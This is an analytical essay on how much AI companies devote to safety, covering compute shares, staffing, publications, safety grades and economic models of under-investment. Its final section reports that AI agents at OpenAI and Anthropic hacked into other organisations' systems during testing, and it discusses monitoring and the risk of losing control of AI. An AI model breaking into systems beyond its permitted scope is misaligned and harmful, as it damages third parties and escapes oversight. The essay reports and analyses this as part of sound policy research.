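Anthropic also reported a safety share of 12% for the computing power used in research and development led by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be added together. If agents accounted for a fifth of all research computing, for example, their safety work would contribute 2.4 points of the overall 6%. The other 3.6 points would come from the remaining four-fifths, where the safety share would be only 4.5%.

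Anthropic considers both estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a safety researcher may spend a week reading what a model wrote. A company could therefore have many safety researchers and still devote only a small share of its computing power to safety.

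A single week may also be unusual. If safety research accounts for 6 of the 100 units of computing power in use while a large model is training, and the training then ends and leaves 50 units temporarily idle, safety's share doubles to 12% even though its researchers have no more computing power than before.

Anthropic decided for itself what to count as safety, and the line is hard to draw. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. That would make the figures more trustworthy, especially if the evaluators could also question what Anthropic counts as safety.

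People who repeat the figure can easily leave out what it is a percentage of. Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The original figure is a share of only the computing used for research and development, which excludes the computers that answer customers' requests. It also covers safety research, not just monitoring.

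Anthropic's 2025 finances show how much the dollar value of a safety percentage depends on which spending it is taken from. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. If 6% of the spending on research and development computing had gone to safety, that would have been $246 million.

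| Base | Size of base | $246 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development computing | $4.1 billion | 6.0% |
| All computing | $6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | 2.5% |

Mistakenly applying 6% to all computing would give $408 million, and applying 12% would give $816 million. The share of all computing would fall if Anthropic gained customers and changed nothing else. If computing for customers doubled, the $246 million would be 2.6% of the total.

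This is only a conversion, because it applies data from one week in 2026 to 2025 costs. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts spending on all computing in 2025 at $7.3 billion, which would make the middle share 3.4%. The last row understates safety's share of expenses because it leaves out safety researchers' pay.

The conversion also assumes that none of the computing for customers protects anyone, which is almost certainly wrong. Anthropic uses programs called constitutional classifiers to screen requests and answers for dangerous material. If these classifiers took 5% of the $2.7 billion, they would add $135 million, and safety would take 5.6% of all computing. Whether to count them depends on what the reader wants to know, because they protect the public now but may do little to make the next model safer.

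### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It committed 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date to this work over the following four years. Mint describes the promise more broadly, as 20% of OpenAI's computing power for safety research.

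The difference soon becomes large in a growing company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised 20 of them to safety. If its computing power then doubled every year, it would have 800 units three years later, and it could keep its promise while giving safety only 2.5% of them.

OpenAI apparently did not keep even the narrower promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. People who lose an argument inside a company may exaggerate how badly it treated them, but Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name.

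Refused requests for computing power are better evidence of how leaders rank safety than the percentage a safety team receives, because a team that receives 3% may have asked for no more. When leaders refuse a request, they have ranked something else higher, at least on that occasion.

### Counting the staff

The Bloomberg columnist asked the leading AI companies how many people worked on safety, and they declined to say. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the estimated 11,000 or more people those companies employed.

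Glass.ai's count was generous in some ways, as it looked for anyone who might work on AI safety, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It also counted work on security and on protecting users' mental health, some of which falls outside the research categories listed for Anthropic. The 3.4% and 6% figures therefore differ in their definition of safety work as well as in their base.

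The search probably missed people, as Mint acknowledges, because someone who works on safety may have no public profile or may not mention safety in it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. None of the three gave its own number, so their objections are hard to assess. If Glass.ai had found only one safety worker in three, the true share would be about 10%.

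A combined figure also hides differences between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. An average that includes xAI may be inaccurate for the other three companies.

Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of what the staff achieve. The columnist mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, or 0.3% of DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000, did much of the company's work on protein folding. That work contributed to a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. The columnist uses these examples to show how few people do such work, but they also show that a small team can produce something important. Five people might likewise come up with a new idea for controlling AI, but checking millions of conversations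 for misuse, or testing each new model before release, probably takes many more.

### What the companies publish

Publications are a measure that outsiders can check without the companies' help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) examined 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. It used an AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, about capabilities or about something else. It then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share had changed.

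OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, and on recent output alone the company might rank level with OpenAI. That is surprising given Anthropic's reputation, but there are several innocent explanations. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the count left out. It may also have begun to write more about products such as its programming assistant without doing less safety research.

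The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so switching three posts from safety to products would lower a typical year's safety share by around 17 percentage points. The study includes the caveat that blog posts and papers are different things, which makes comparing DeepMind with the other two unreliable. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots.

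Secrecy may distort the count even more. Companies rarely publish the research that gives their best models an advantage, but they can often share safety research with little harm to their business. Safety could therefore make up half of a company's published research but only a small part of all its research. A company that stopped publishing capability research would appear much more focused on safety by this measure, even if its work stayed the same.

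### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) grades nine companies on safety in six areas. It does not measure spending, although people sometimes treat a good grade as a sign of generous investment. Seven experts assigned the grades using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area that covers threats to humanity's survival, no company did better than D+.

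None of the indicators measures the size of a company's safety budget, and ten of them concern how openly it shares information. A company could therefore improve some of its grades at little cost, for example by publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers. If it doubled its safety budget in secret, its grades would not improve until the results became visible.

The graders' views matter because the graders chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long demanded aggressive action against catastrophic risk and several of the graders share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to modify. Mistral's customers can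 add their own safety controls, and a measure of Mistral's spending would not include what those customers spend.

The grades are still useful because the graders tried to judge results that a budget doesn't show, such as whether anyone outside the company tests a model before release.

### A fund that several companies share

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body to work on the safety of the most advanced models. That October it announced an AI Safety Fund to pay outside researchers, with more than $10 million to start. The total included gifts from foundations and individual philanthropists, and the announcement did not list how much each company had promised.

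If the four companies had paid the whole $10 million in equal shares, each would have given $2.5 million. The full $10 million is about 4% of the $246 million in the conversion above, and 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 expenses. These comparisons are only rough because they set a fund's opening sum against one company's costs two years later.

On the free-riding view, AI companies would pay little into such a fund because its results are open to all of them, including those that paid nothing, while a company's own safety research can also improve its products. But the companies might have a better reason to spend the money in-house. Their own researchers have the closest access to the newest models, and a grant to a university may achieve less without that access. To tell the two reasons apart, one could check whether payments rose once every member had to match the others, as with NATO's shared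 facilities.

### What a share can show about ranking

Measured by either computing or staff, most of these companies' resources go to work they don't call safety, even at companies described as "safety-focused". Anthropic used about 94% of its research computing for such work during the sample week. Even if Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, about nine in ten staff at the four companies would have other jobs.

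A company can give safety a small share of its resources and still rank it high. The ranking shows only when something runs short. If Anthropic's safety researchers received every computer they asked for before any other team received one, safety would rank first even if they asked for 6% of the computers. Another company might give safety 15% in a good year and take it all back when a rival released a better model, so safety would rank lower there despite its larger share.

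The pledges to pause development are more revealing, because a pause would require a company to give up new models for safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger levels. In some cases a pause would now depend on what competitors do. That suggests safety ranks below keeping up with rivals, although a company that weakened its promise might still pause when the danger arrives. A more direct test is how the companies moved staff and computing after the incidents of July 2026.

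Competitors may also affect the shares. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on slowing the frontier. If its safety share then rose, Anthropic would have been holding it down partly because of what others were doing. That would be evidence that each company's choice depends on what the others do, and that Anthropic's stated purpose alone doesn't decide where safety ranks.

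None of this establishes under-investment, because a share does not show what further spending would achieve. On the 2025 figures, one percentage point of Anthropic's research computing is worth $41 million. Models of the right share depend on assumptions about how much protection moving that computing to safety would add and what the other research would lose. The extra computing could be very valuable if safety researchers are short of it, but much of it might sit idle if they are short of good ideas or trained people.

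The graders called the companies' efforts against threats to humanity's survival "entirely inadequate", and questioned the reliance on interpretability because detecting a problem does not prevent it. This does not show that the companies spend too little, because protection can also be inadequate when nobody yet knows how to provide it. In that case, spending more on the same work would achieve little, though funding a search for something better might be very worthwhile.

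Safety research could also fall behind capability research even if its share of resources stayed the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from tests of what models can do, may not show whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and they propose ways to measure this. If automation doubled the output of capability research per unit of computing but raised that of safety research by only half, a company that kept its safety share at 6% would produce a quarter less safety work for each advance in capability.

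## Whether self-interest pays for enough AI safety

Anthropic's incentive to give safety more than 6% of its research computing depends on who would gain from the extra work. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent refund policies, but most of the benefit of keeping a future model under human control goes to people who will never buy anything from the company.

A company that discovers how to detect deception in a model can sell a more trustworthy product. If it publishes the method, rivals can use it too, which makes the public safer still but means the company has paid for its competitors' research. Self-interest should therefore lead companies to fund a good deal of safety work, and the dispute is over how much.

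### Sales, reputation and lawsuits

People who think self-interest will lead companies to invest enough in AI safety can point to pressure from recruits as well as customers. In his second essay on pacing AI development, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

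Thezvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, in which case rivals could match them and still do far too little. Also, recruits can reward only what they know about, and they are unlikely to know how many computers a rival's safety team asked for and did not get.

In theory, liability alone could make companies take enough care, because a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose the level of precaution that is best for society. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out this result and the conditions it needs, including well-informed companies and courts that work properly. He thinks market forces usefully reinforce liability for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers.

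### What a company cannot lose

Liability gives a company a weaker incentive to prevent harm when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $10 trillion of damage. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance, saving the public $5 billion a year on average. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so the programme would save it only $250 million a year, less than the programme costs. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

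Trout gives several other reasons why AI companies may take too little care, though none of them measures actual under-investment. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and its results spread to competitors. The companies are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be optimists. The companies also share a reputation, so an accident like Three Mile Island at one would hurt the careful ones too.

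Competition can also stop companies from taking precautions they all want. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), each week that one company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model face a similar problem, since each gains less from its own care when others are careless.

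### Who pays for a safer chatbot

Even where customers do pay, the money may not reach the company best placed to do the work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

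The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using it. Each agency then decides whether to add safety training of its own. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. The provider earns the fees and pays for its own training and for running the model. Each agency earns income from sales and pays its ordinary costs, the fee, any training it adds and the cost of accidents.

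The provider's training helps every agency. An agency can add its own training, which helps only itself but suits its business better. If the provider supplies n units of training and an agency adds k, the agency's protection is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each additional unit of protection reduces the cost of accidents by less than the one before. Each agency therefore has a target level of protection, and adds enough training to make up any shortfall left by the provider.

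Suppose there are eight agencies, each with a target of 10. Let ρ be one half, so n^ρ is the square root of n, and let each unit of training cost 1. The provider gets one of its units free, because the model already has that much safety before any extra training.

| Provider supplies | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Total cost to all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 2 | 8 | 3 + 64 = 67 |
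| 16 units | 4 | 6 | 15 + 48 = 63 |

The nine firms together reach the target most cheaply when the provider does sixteen units of training. But the provider stops at four if it charges a flat subscription and can bargain for only half of what its training saves the agencies. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has chosen how much to train. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

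The chatbots in this example end up equally safe either way, because the agencies make up the difference at a higher cost. When there are many agencies, the provider may do so much training that they add none. In that case, a shortfall in the provider's training can make the chatbots less safe as well as waste money.

Competition pushes the agencies in the other direction. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others, so much of its gain comes at their expense and doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. In the example, if accident costs halve when protection doubles and the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the most profitable level of protection for the industry is about 5.5 under Tsoy's formulas, but the agencies choose 10.

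The agencies do "too much" only if profit is all that matters. The best level rises to 9.9 once the calculation includes what consumers gain from cheaper and more plentiful services. That figure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the agencies may still be doing too little for society as a whole.

In this model, a legal minimum for either the provider or the agencies never lowers total protection, although a very strict one could drive firms out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak rule could backfire. A subsidy to the provider might deal with the bargaining problem more directly.

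Tsoy has no data on real companies and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model makes it plausible that a competitive market will pay for polite, accurate chatbots, but it gives no reason to expect the market to pay for protection against dangers whose costs never appear in an agency's accounts.

### Whether outside work replaces the companies' own

When the provider in Tsoy's model trains more, the agencies train less. An argument from September 2026 extends this reasoning to charities and independent researchers. According to this argument, a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on stronger models. If a charity pays for safety work that the company was about to do, the company can spend the saving on capability research. This is crowding out, and the saving may also increase the danger.

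The second part of the argument is that attention to safety rises after visible accidents and then fades, so preventing minor accidents may remove the pressure that would have led to stronger protection.

Neither part applies to work that companies have little commercial reason to do and that does not hide warning signs. Examples are research on controlling much more capable models, methods for checking that countries obey a treaty, and campaigns for regulation. Outside work also adds something when it exceeds what the company would have done, as with the foundation's larger gift in the earlier example.

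Outsiders can even lead companies to do more safety work by making it cheaper instead of doing it for them. In the travel example, halving the price of an agency's training raises its target from 10 to about 14. A published method that cuts the cost of testing a model could have the same effect.

The part about alarm is weaker because it depends on a warning serious enough to change policy but mild enough to survive, and nobody can count on that. It also stops working once a model could take control, because the first visible sign might then be the disaster itself. Leaving known faults in place to keep people worried would cause fairly certain harm for a speculative benefit.

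### Insurance

Insurance might give companies a reason to care about losses too large for them to pay. It can also make them careless because the insurer will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Insurers can charge risky companies more, leave part of each loss with the company, inspect its work, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores their conditions. Some have also funded safety research.

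Insurance has a mixed record. Critics have documented insurers who underpriced risks to win business, or who encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, where ordinary market discipline is weakest. He does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear by itself, so he proposes a legal requirement to carry insurance, limited to catastrophic risks. Preferably, one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

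A mutual insurer covering all the main developers would benefit from safer methods whichever developer used them, so it could sensibly pay for research that no single developer would fund. American nuclear companies already have a similar arrangement, in which their mutual insurer takes inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) into account.

But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. Suppose the company in the earlier example buys $100 billion of cover against the $10 trillion accident. If the chance of a claim is 1 in 1,000 each year, a fair annual premium is $100 million. Halving that chance would cut the premium by $50 million, far too little to justify a $1 billion safety programme. The insurer would have no reason to insist on the programme either. London's fire insurers likewise built a brigade to suit the property they insured.

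Insurance therefore looks most useful for precautions that are cheap compared with the cover, such as inspections and secure computers. The narrow scheme Trout prefers would still leave most of the losses from a worldwide disaster uninsured. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

### What a country should spend

None of these incentives shows how much safety would be best for everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) approaches this question using the value American agencies place on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is 5% to 6% of GDP a year, the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely.

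In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and AI safety for ten years, then face a single chance of extinction. In the baseline, that chance is 1% if they spend nothing on safety. Removing the risk completely may be impossible, so the model treats half of it as fixed, however much people spend. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable part, spending a second year's GDP would halve what was left of it, and so on. If X is total spending in years of GDP, the risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−X).

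Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The calculation leaves out the welfare of future generations. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the best level to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the uncertain numbers, and the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, because the danger was small or the money did little to reduce it.

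These results look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The first $85,000 of the $134,000, equal to one year's GDP per person, would buy a reduction worth only $25,000. The equations appear to weigh ten years of safety spending against only one year of lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the best choice in the baseline is to spend nothing, and the simulations need the same correction.

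Heavy spending again looks worthwhile if the danger is greater. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, spending the first year's GDP would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 a person.

A much smaller programme is easier to justify. If $1 billion of research lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the reduction would be worth $34 billion to about 340 million Americans. The research would have to be roughly 80 times as effective as Jones's baseline assumes. That is possible for the first good projects in a young field, but no one has measured it. The company that paid the $1 billion would receive very little of the $34 billion.

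If the danger is great enough, it may be better not to build the technology at all. In the baseline of *The Economics of p(doom)*, where AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, society should develop AI only if the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

### Dividing one company's computers

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a choice closer to the one AI companies face. A company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over the next 18 months, its models progress from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period is 75%.

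Some of the danger builds up with each month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computers, since staff can learn from models already in use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

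A regulator then takes computing power from customers until they lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received. If the regulator keeps the split constant, safety's share rises to 14.8%, customers' share falls to 35.2%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57.7%.

The same sacrifice achieves more if safety gets most of its extra computers early. In the best plan Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when computers are fewer and models weaker.

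The extra computers could also come from capability research. That would delay more powerful models and give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for better services. The best choice depends partly on whether computers used for capability research can later be used to serve customers.

| Services customers give up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research can pay too, and its computers can later serve customers | Risk if research can pay too, but they cannot |
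|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Whether capability research contributes hardly matters at the smallest sacrifice, but it matters more when the sacrifice is larger or capability research starts with a larger share. Above a starting share of about 64%, slowing research is the cheaper source in any case. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went on something other than paying customers. Gan takes this as a reason to slow capability research, but notes that the 73% includes free users and internal use.

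The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the model's assumptions, and Gan does not present it as a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, as does the judgement that careful regulation would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to set how productive safety research is. If the starting risk is 25%, the same plan reduces it to 14%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months of progress are over, and that the regulator can see and control how the company uses every computer.

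Gan chose the 11.5% sacrifice as a policy setting, so the model shows how to allocate a given sacrifice well but not how large it should be. Almost no one would consider a 51% risk safe enough. The model also leaves out the company's own interests. A real company would lose revenue from the customers it served less, while other people would get almost all of the benefit from the added safety.

### The proposed shares

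Several groups have proposed what share of resources should go to safety without using a model of this kind. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests legal minimums for how companies use their computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety work that is open to scrutiny, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

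*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) focuses on capability research. In its example of what a company might disclose, this research takes 66% of the company's computing power without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20% and customers receive 51%. The 20% figure is not an estimate of a safe level.

To compare the proposals on a common base, the table applies the one-third share proposed by Bengio and colleagues to computing power alone. It assumes that research takes 68% of the total, as in a sample disclosure by Dean and Larsen.

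| Allocation | Safety's share of all computing | Safety's share of research computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 5% | 9% | Assumption |
| Gan's constant share, paid for by customers | 14.8% | 23% | Calculation from assumed risks and returns |
| Bengio and colleagues | about 23% | 33% | Judgement |
| AI Futures Project | 25% | at least 83% | Judgement, given as an example |

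The third proposed by Bengio and colleagues and the 25% proposed by the AI Futures Project would give safety about the same amount of computing. But the first would leave 45% of all computing for capability research and the second 5% or less, so a debate about safety's share alone would miss most of the disagreement.

A limit on capability research may also be easier to enforce than a minimum for safety. A company that must reach a minimum has a reason to relabel other work as safety. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, so a company would gain less by relabelling. They think strict auditing could keep errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could exceed the 4% listed as other research in their sample disclosure.

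All of these proposals specify a single share, a minimum or a limit. In Gan's model, a constant share wastes part of what customers give up, because the same sacrifice prevents more harm when safety research gets its computers early. A company that waited for its customers to demand more safety would probably provide those computers late, since demand would grow only as the dangers became visible.

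## Whether AI companies reorder their priorities after visible harm

The dangers of AI became much more visible in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The rival explanations for why companies rank safety low predict different responses to a shock, so what the companies did next helps show which is right. Their earlier conduct matters too, because a company that was already giving safety more weight may have continued to do so regardless of the disclosures.

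### The rules before July

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs before it goes ahead with more dangerous models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In the first version, from September 2023, it sorted models into levels of danger and promised to define level 4, including the warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 protections, but without having set out those warning signs in detail. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to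 a later revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the revision, but a promise that a company can rewrite by itself is weak evidence of what it will do under pressure.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had the kind of lead that its revised policy requires for a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post sharply critical of the company, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that by waiting it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was much longer than the six weeks that made headlines in November, and it began before the July disclosures, so visible harm is not the only thing that makes Anthropic wait.

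### What the companies moved

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins that Meta disclosed in August and Google in September. All of these break-ins happened while the companies were testing models.

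The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That page summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July. Its sources include The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

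| When (2026) | Change | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models | Two weeks | The Next Web |
| August | OpenAI put its largest training run on hold | One run | The Next Web |
| August | OpenAI began closer monitoring of its riskiest work | About 20% more computing for that work | The Next Web |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Until it is confident in further safeguards | Newsroom America |
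| 28 September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model | KTVU |
| By 30 September | OpenAI moved computing from training towards safety work | 5% to 10% of its computing | Newsroom America |
| By 30 November | Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security projects | Dozens, then more than 100 others | Mathur |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a later start for its next model's training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Mathur |
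| 30 November | Anthropic announced a wait before new frontier models help with research into stronger ones | 14 days | Mathur |

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Restricting one model does not necessarily free resources for safety. On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total allotment fell by only about 2%. Unless the other models were being used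 for safety research, OpenAI had mainly changed which models it worked on.

Chen's 5% to 10% is more direct evidence, but it is the share of computing moved to safety, not safety's total share. If safety had 2% of OpenAI's computing beforehand, it would now have 7% to 12%. The figure also appears to be a share of all OpenAI's computing, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing and covers a week in July before most of these changes.

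The transfer includes monitoring, which could account for all of it. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, covering a quarter of OpenAI's computing would take 5% of the total, and covering half would take 10%. OpenAI says it now monitors every training run. That is an improvement, but it is closer to a routine part of training than to research on controlling stronger models. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled its earlier promise of 20% for such research, which is another reason to want a breakdown of the transfer.

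Besides moving dates, Anthropic moved 100 people to safety work. According to thezvi, it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so this was roughly 2% of its staff. The change is larger relative to its safety staff. Even if Anthropic already had 357 safety workers, three times the outside estimate that it disputes, another 100 would be an increase of 28%.

Some of the newcomers are senior technical leaders, and the earlier group came mainly from teams that train and run models. The FBI made no such transfer after its 1998 plan. But the delay may have made Anthropic's staff easier to spare, since people who prepare a training run have less urgent work when the run is postponed by six weeks. If most of them stay on safety projects after training starts in January, the transfer will be much better evidence that Anthropic has reordered its priorities.

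### New information or new attention

OpenAI's leaders may have responded because they learned the danger was greater than they had thought. Greg Brockman, its president, has said the company underestimated its own models' hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. On that account, the company's earlier priorities may have been reasonable given what he believed, and it corrected them when the evidence changed.

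But the New York Times reported that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees told executives, including Brockman, that the company was not monitoring models properly during training. Both accounts can be true, because executives who thought the agents were weak hackers would have seen less need to watch them. Monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs is also expensive enough that a manager might postpone it.

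Even so, a company that is warned but acts only after an accident behaves as the mission view suggests. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that many teams at OpenAI were "dropping everything" in August to detect and prevent similar incidents. Leaders who move from one troubled goal to the next would produce this kind of burst of effort. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further, arguing in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI had sidelined basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident.

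Free-riding does not explain this lapse well, because nobody outside OpenAI could have monitored its training runs and the company had plenty to lose from an attack by its own agents. It may not have lost many customers. Its annualised revenue rose by 20% in July, but most of July came before the disclosure, so this is weak evidence of how customers reacted.

Free-riding may have more to do with what the companies chose to improve. Much of Anthropic's new work protects its own property. It has built restricted computing clusters that make its models and trade secrets harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The public benefits too, since a thief could misuse a stolen model, but Anthropic would have good reason to pay for much of this even if it cared only about itself. Knowing how many of the transferred staff went to this work, and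 how many to keeping future models under control, would help show whether the company now gives more weight to other people's losses.

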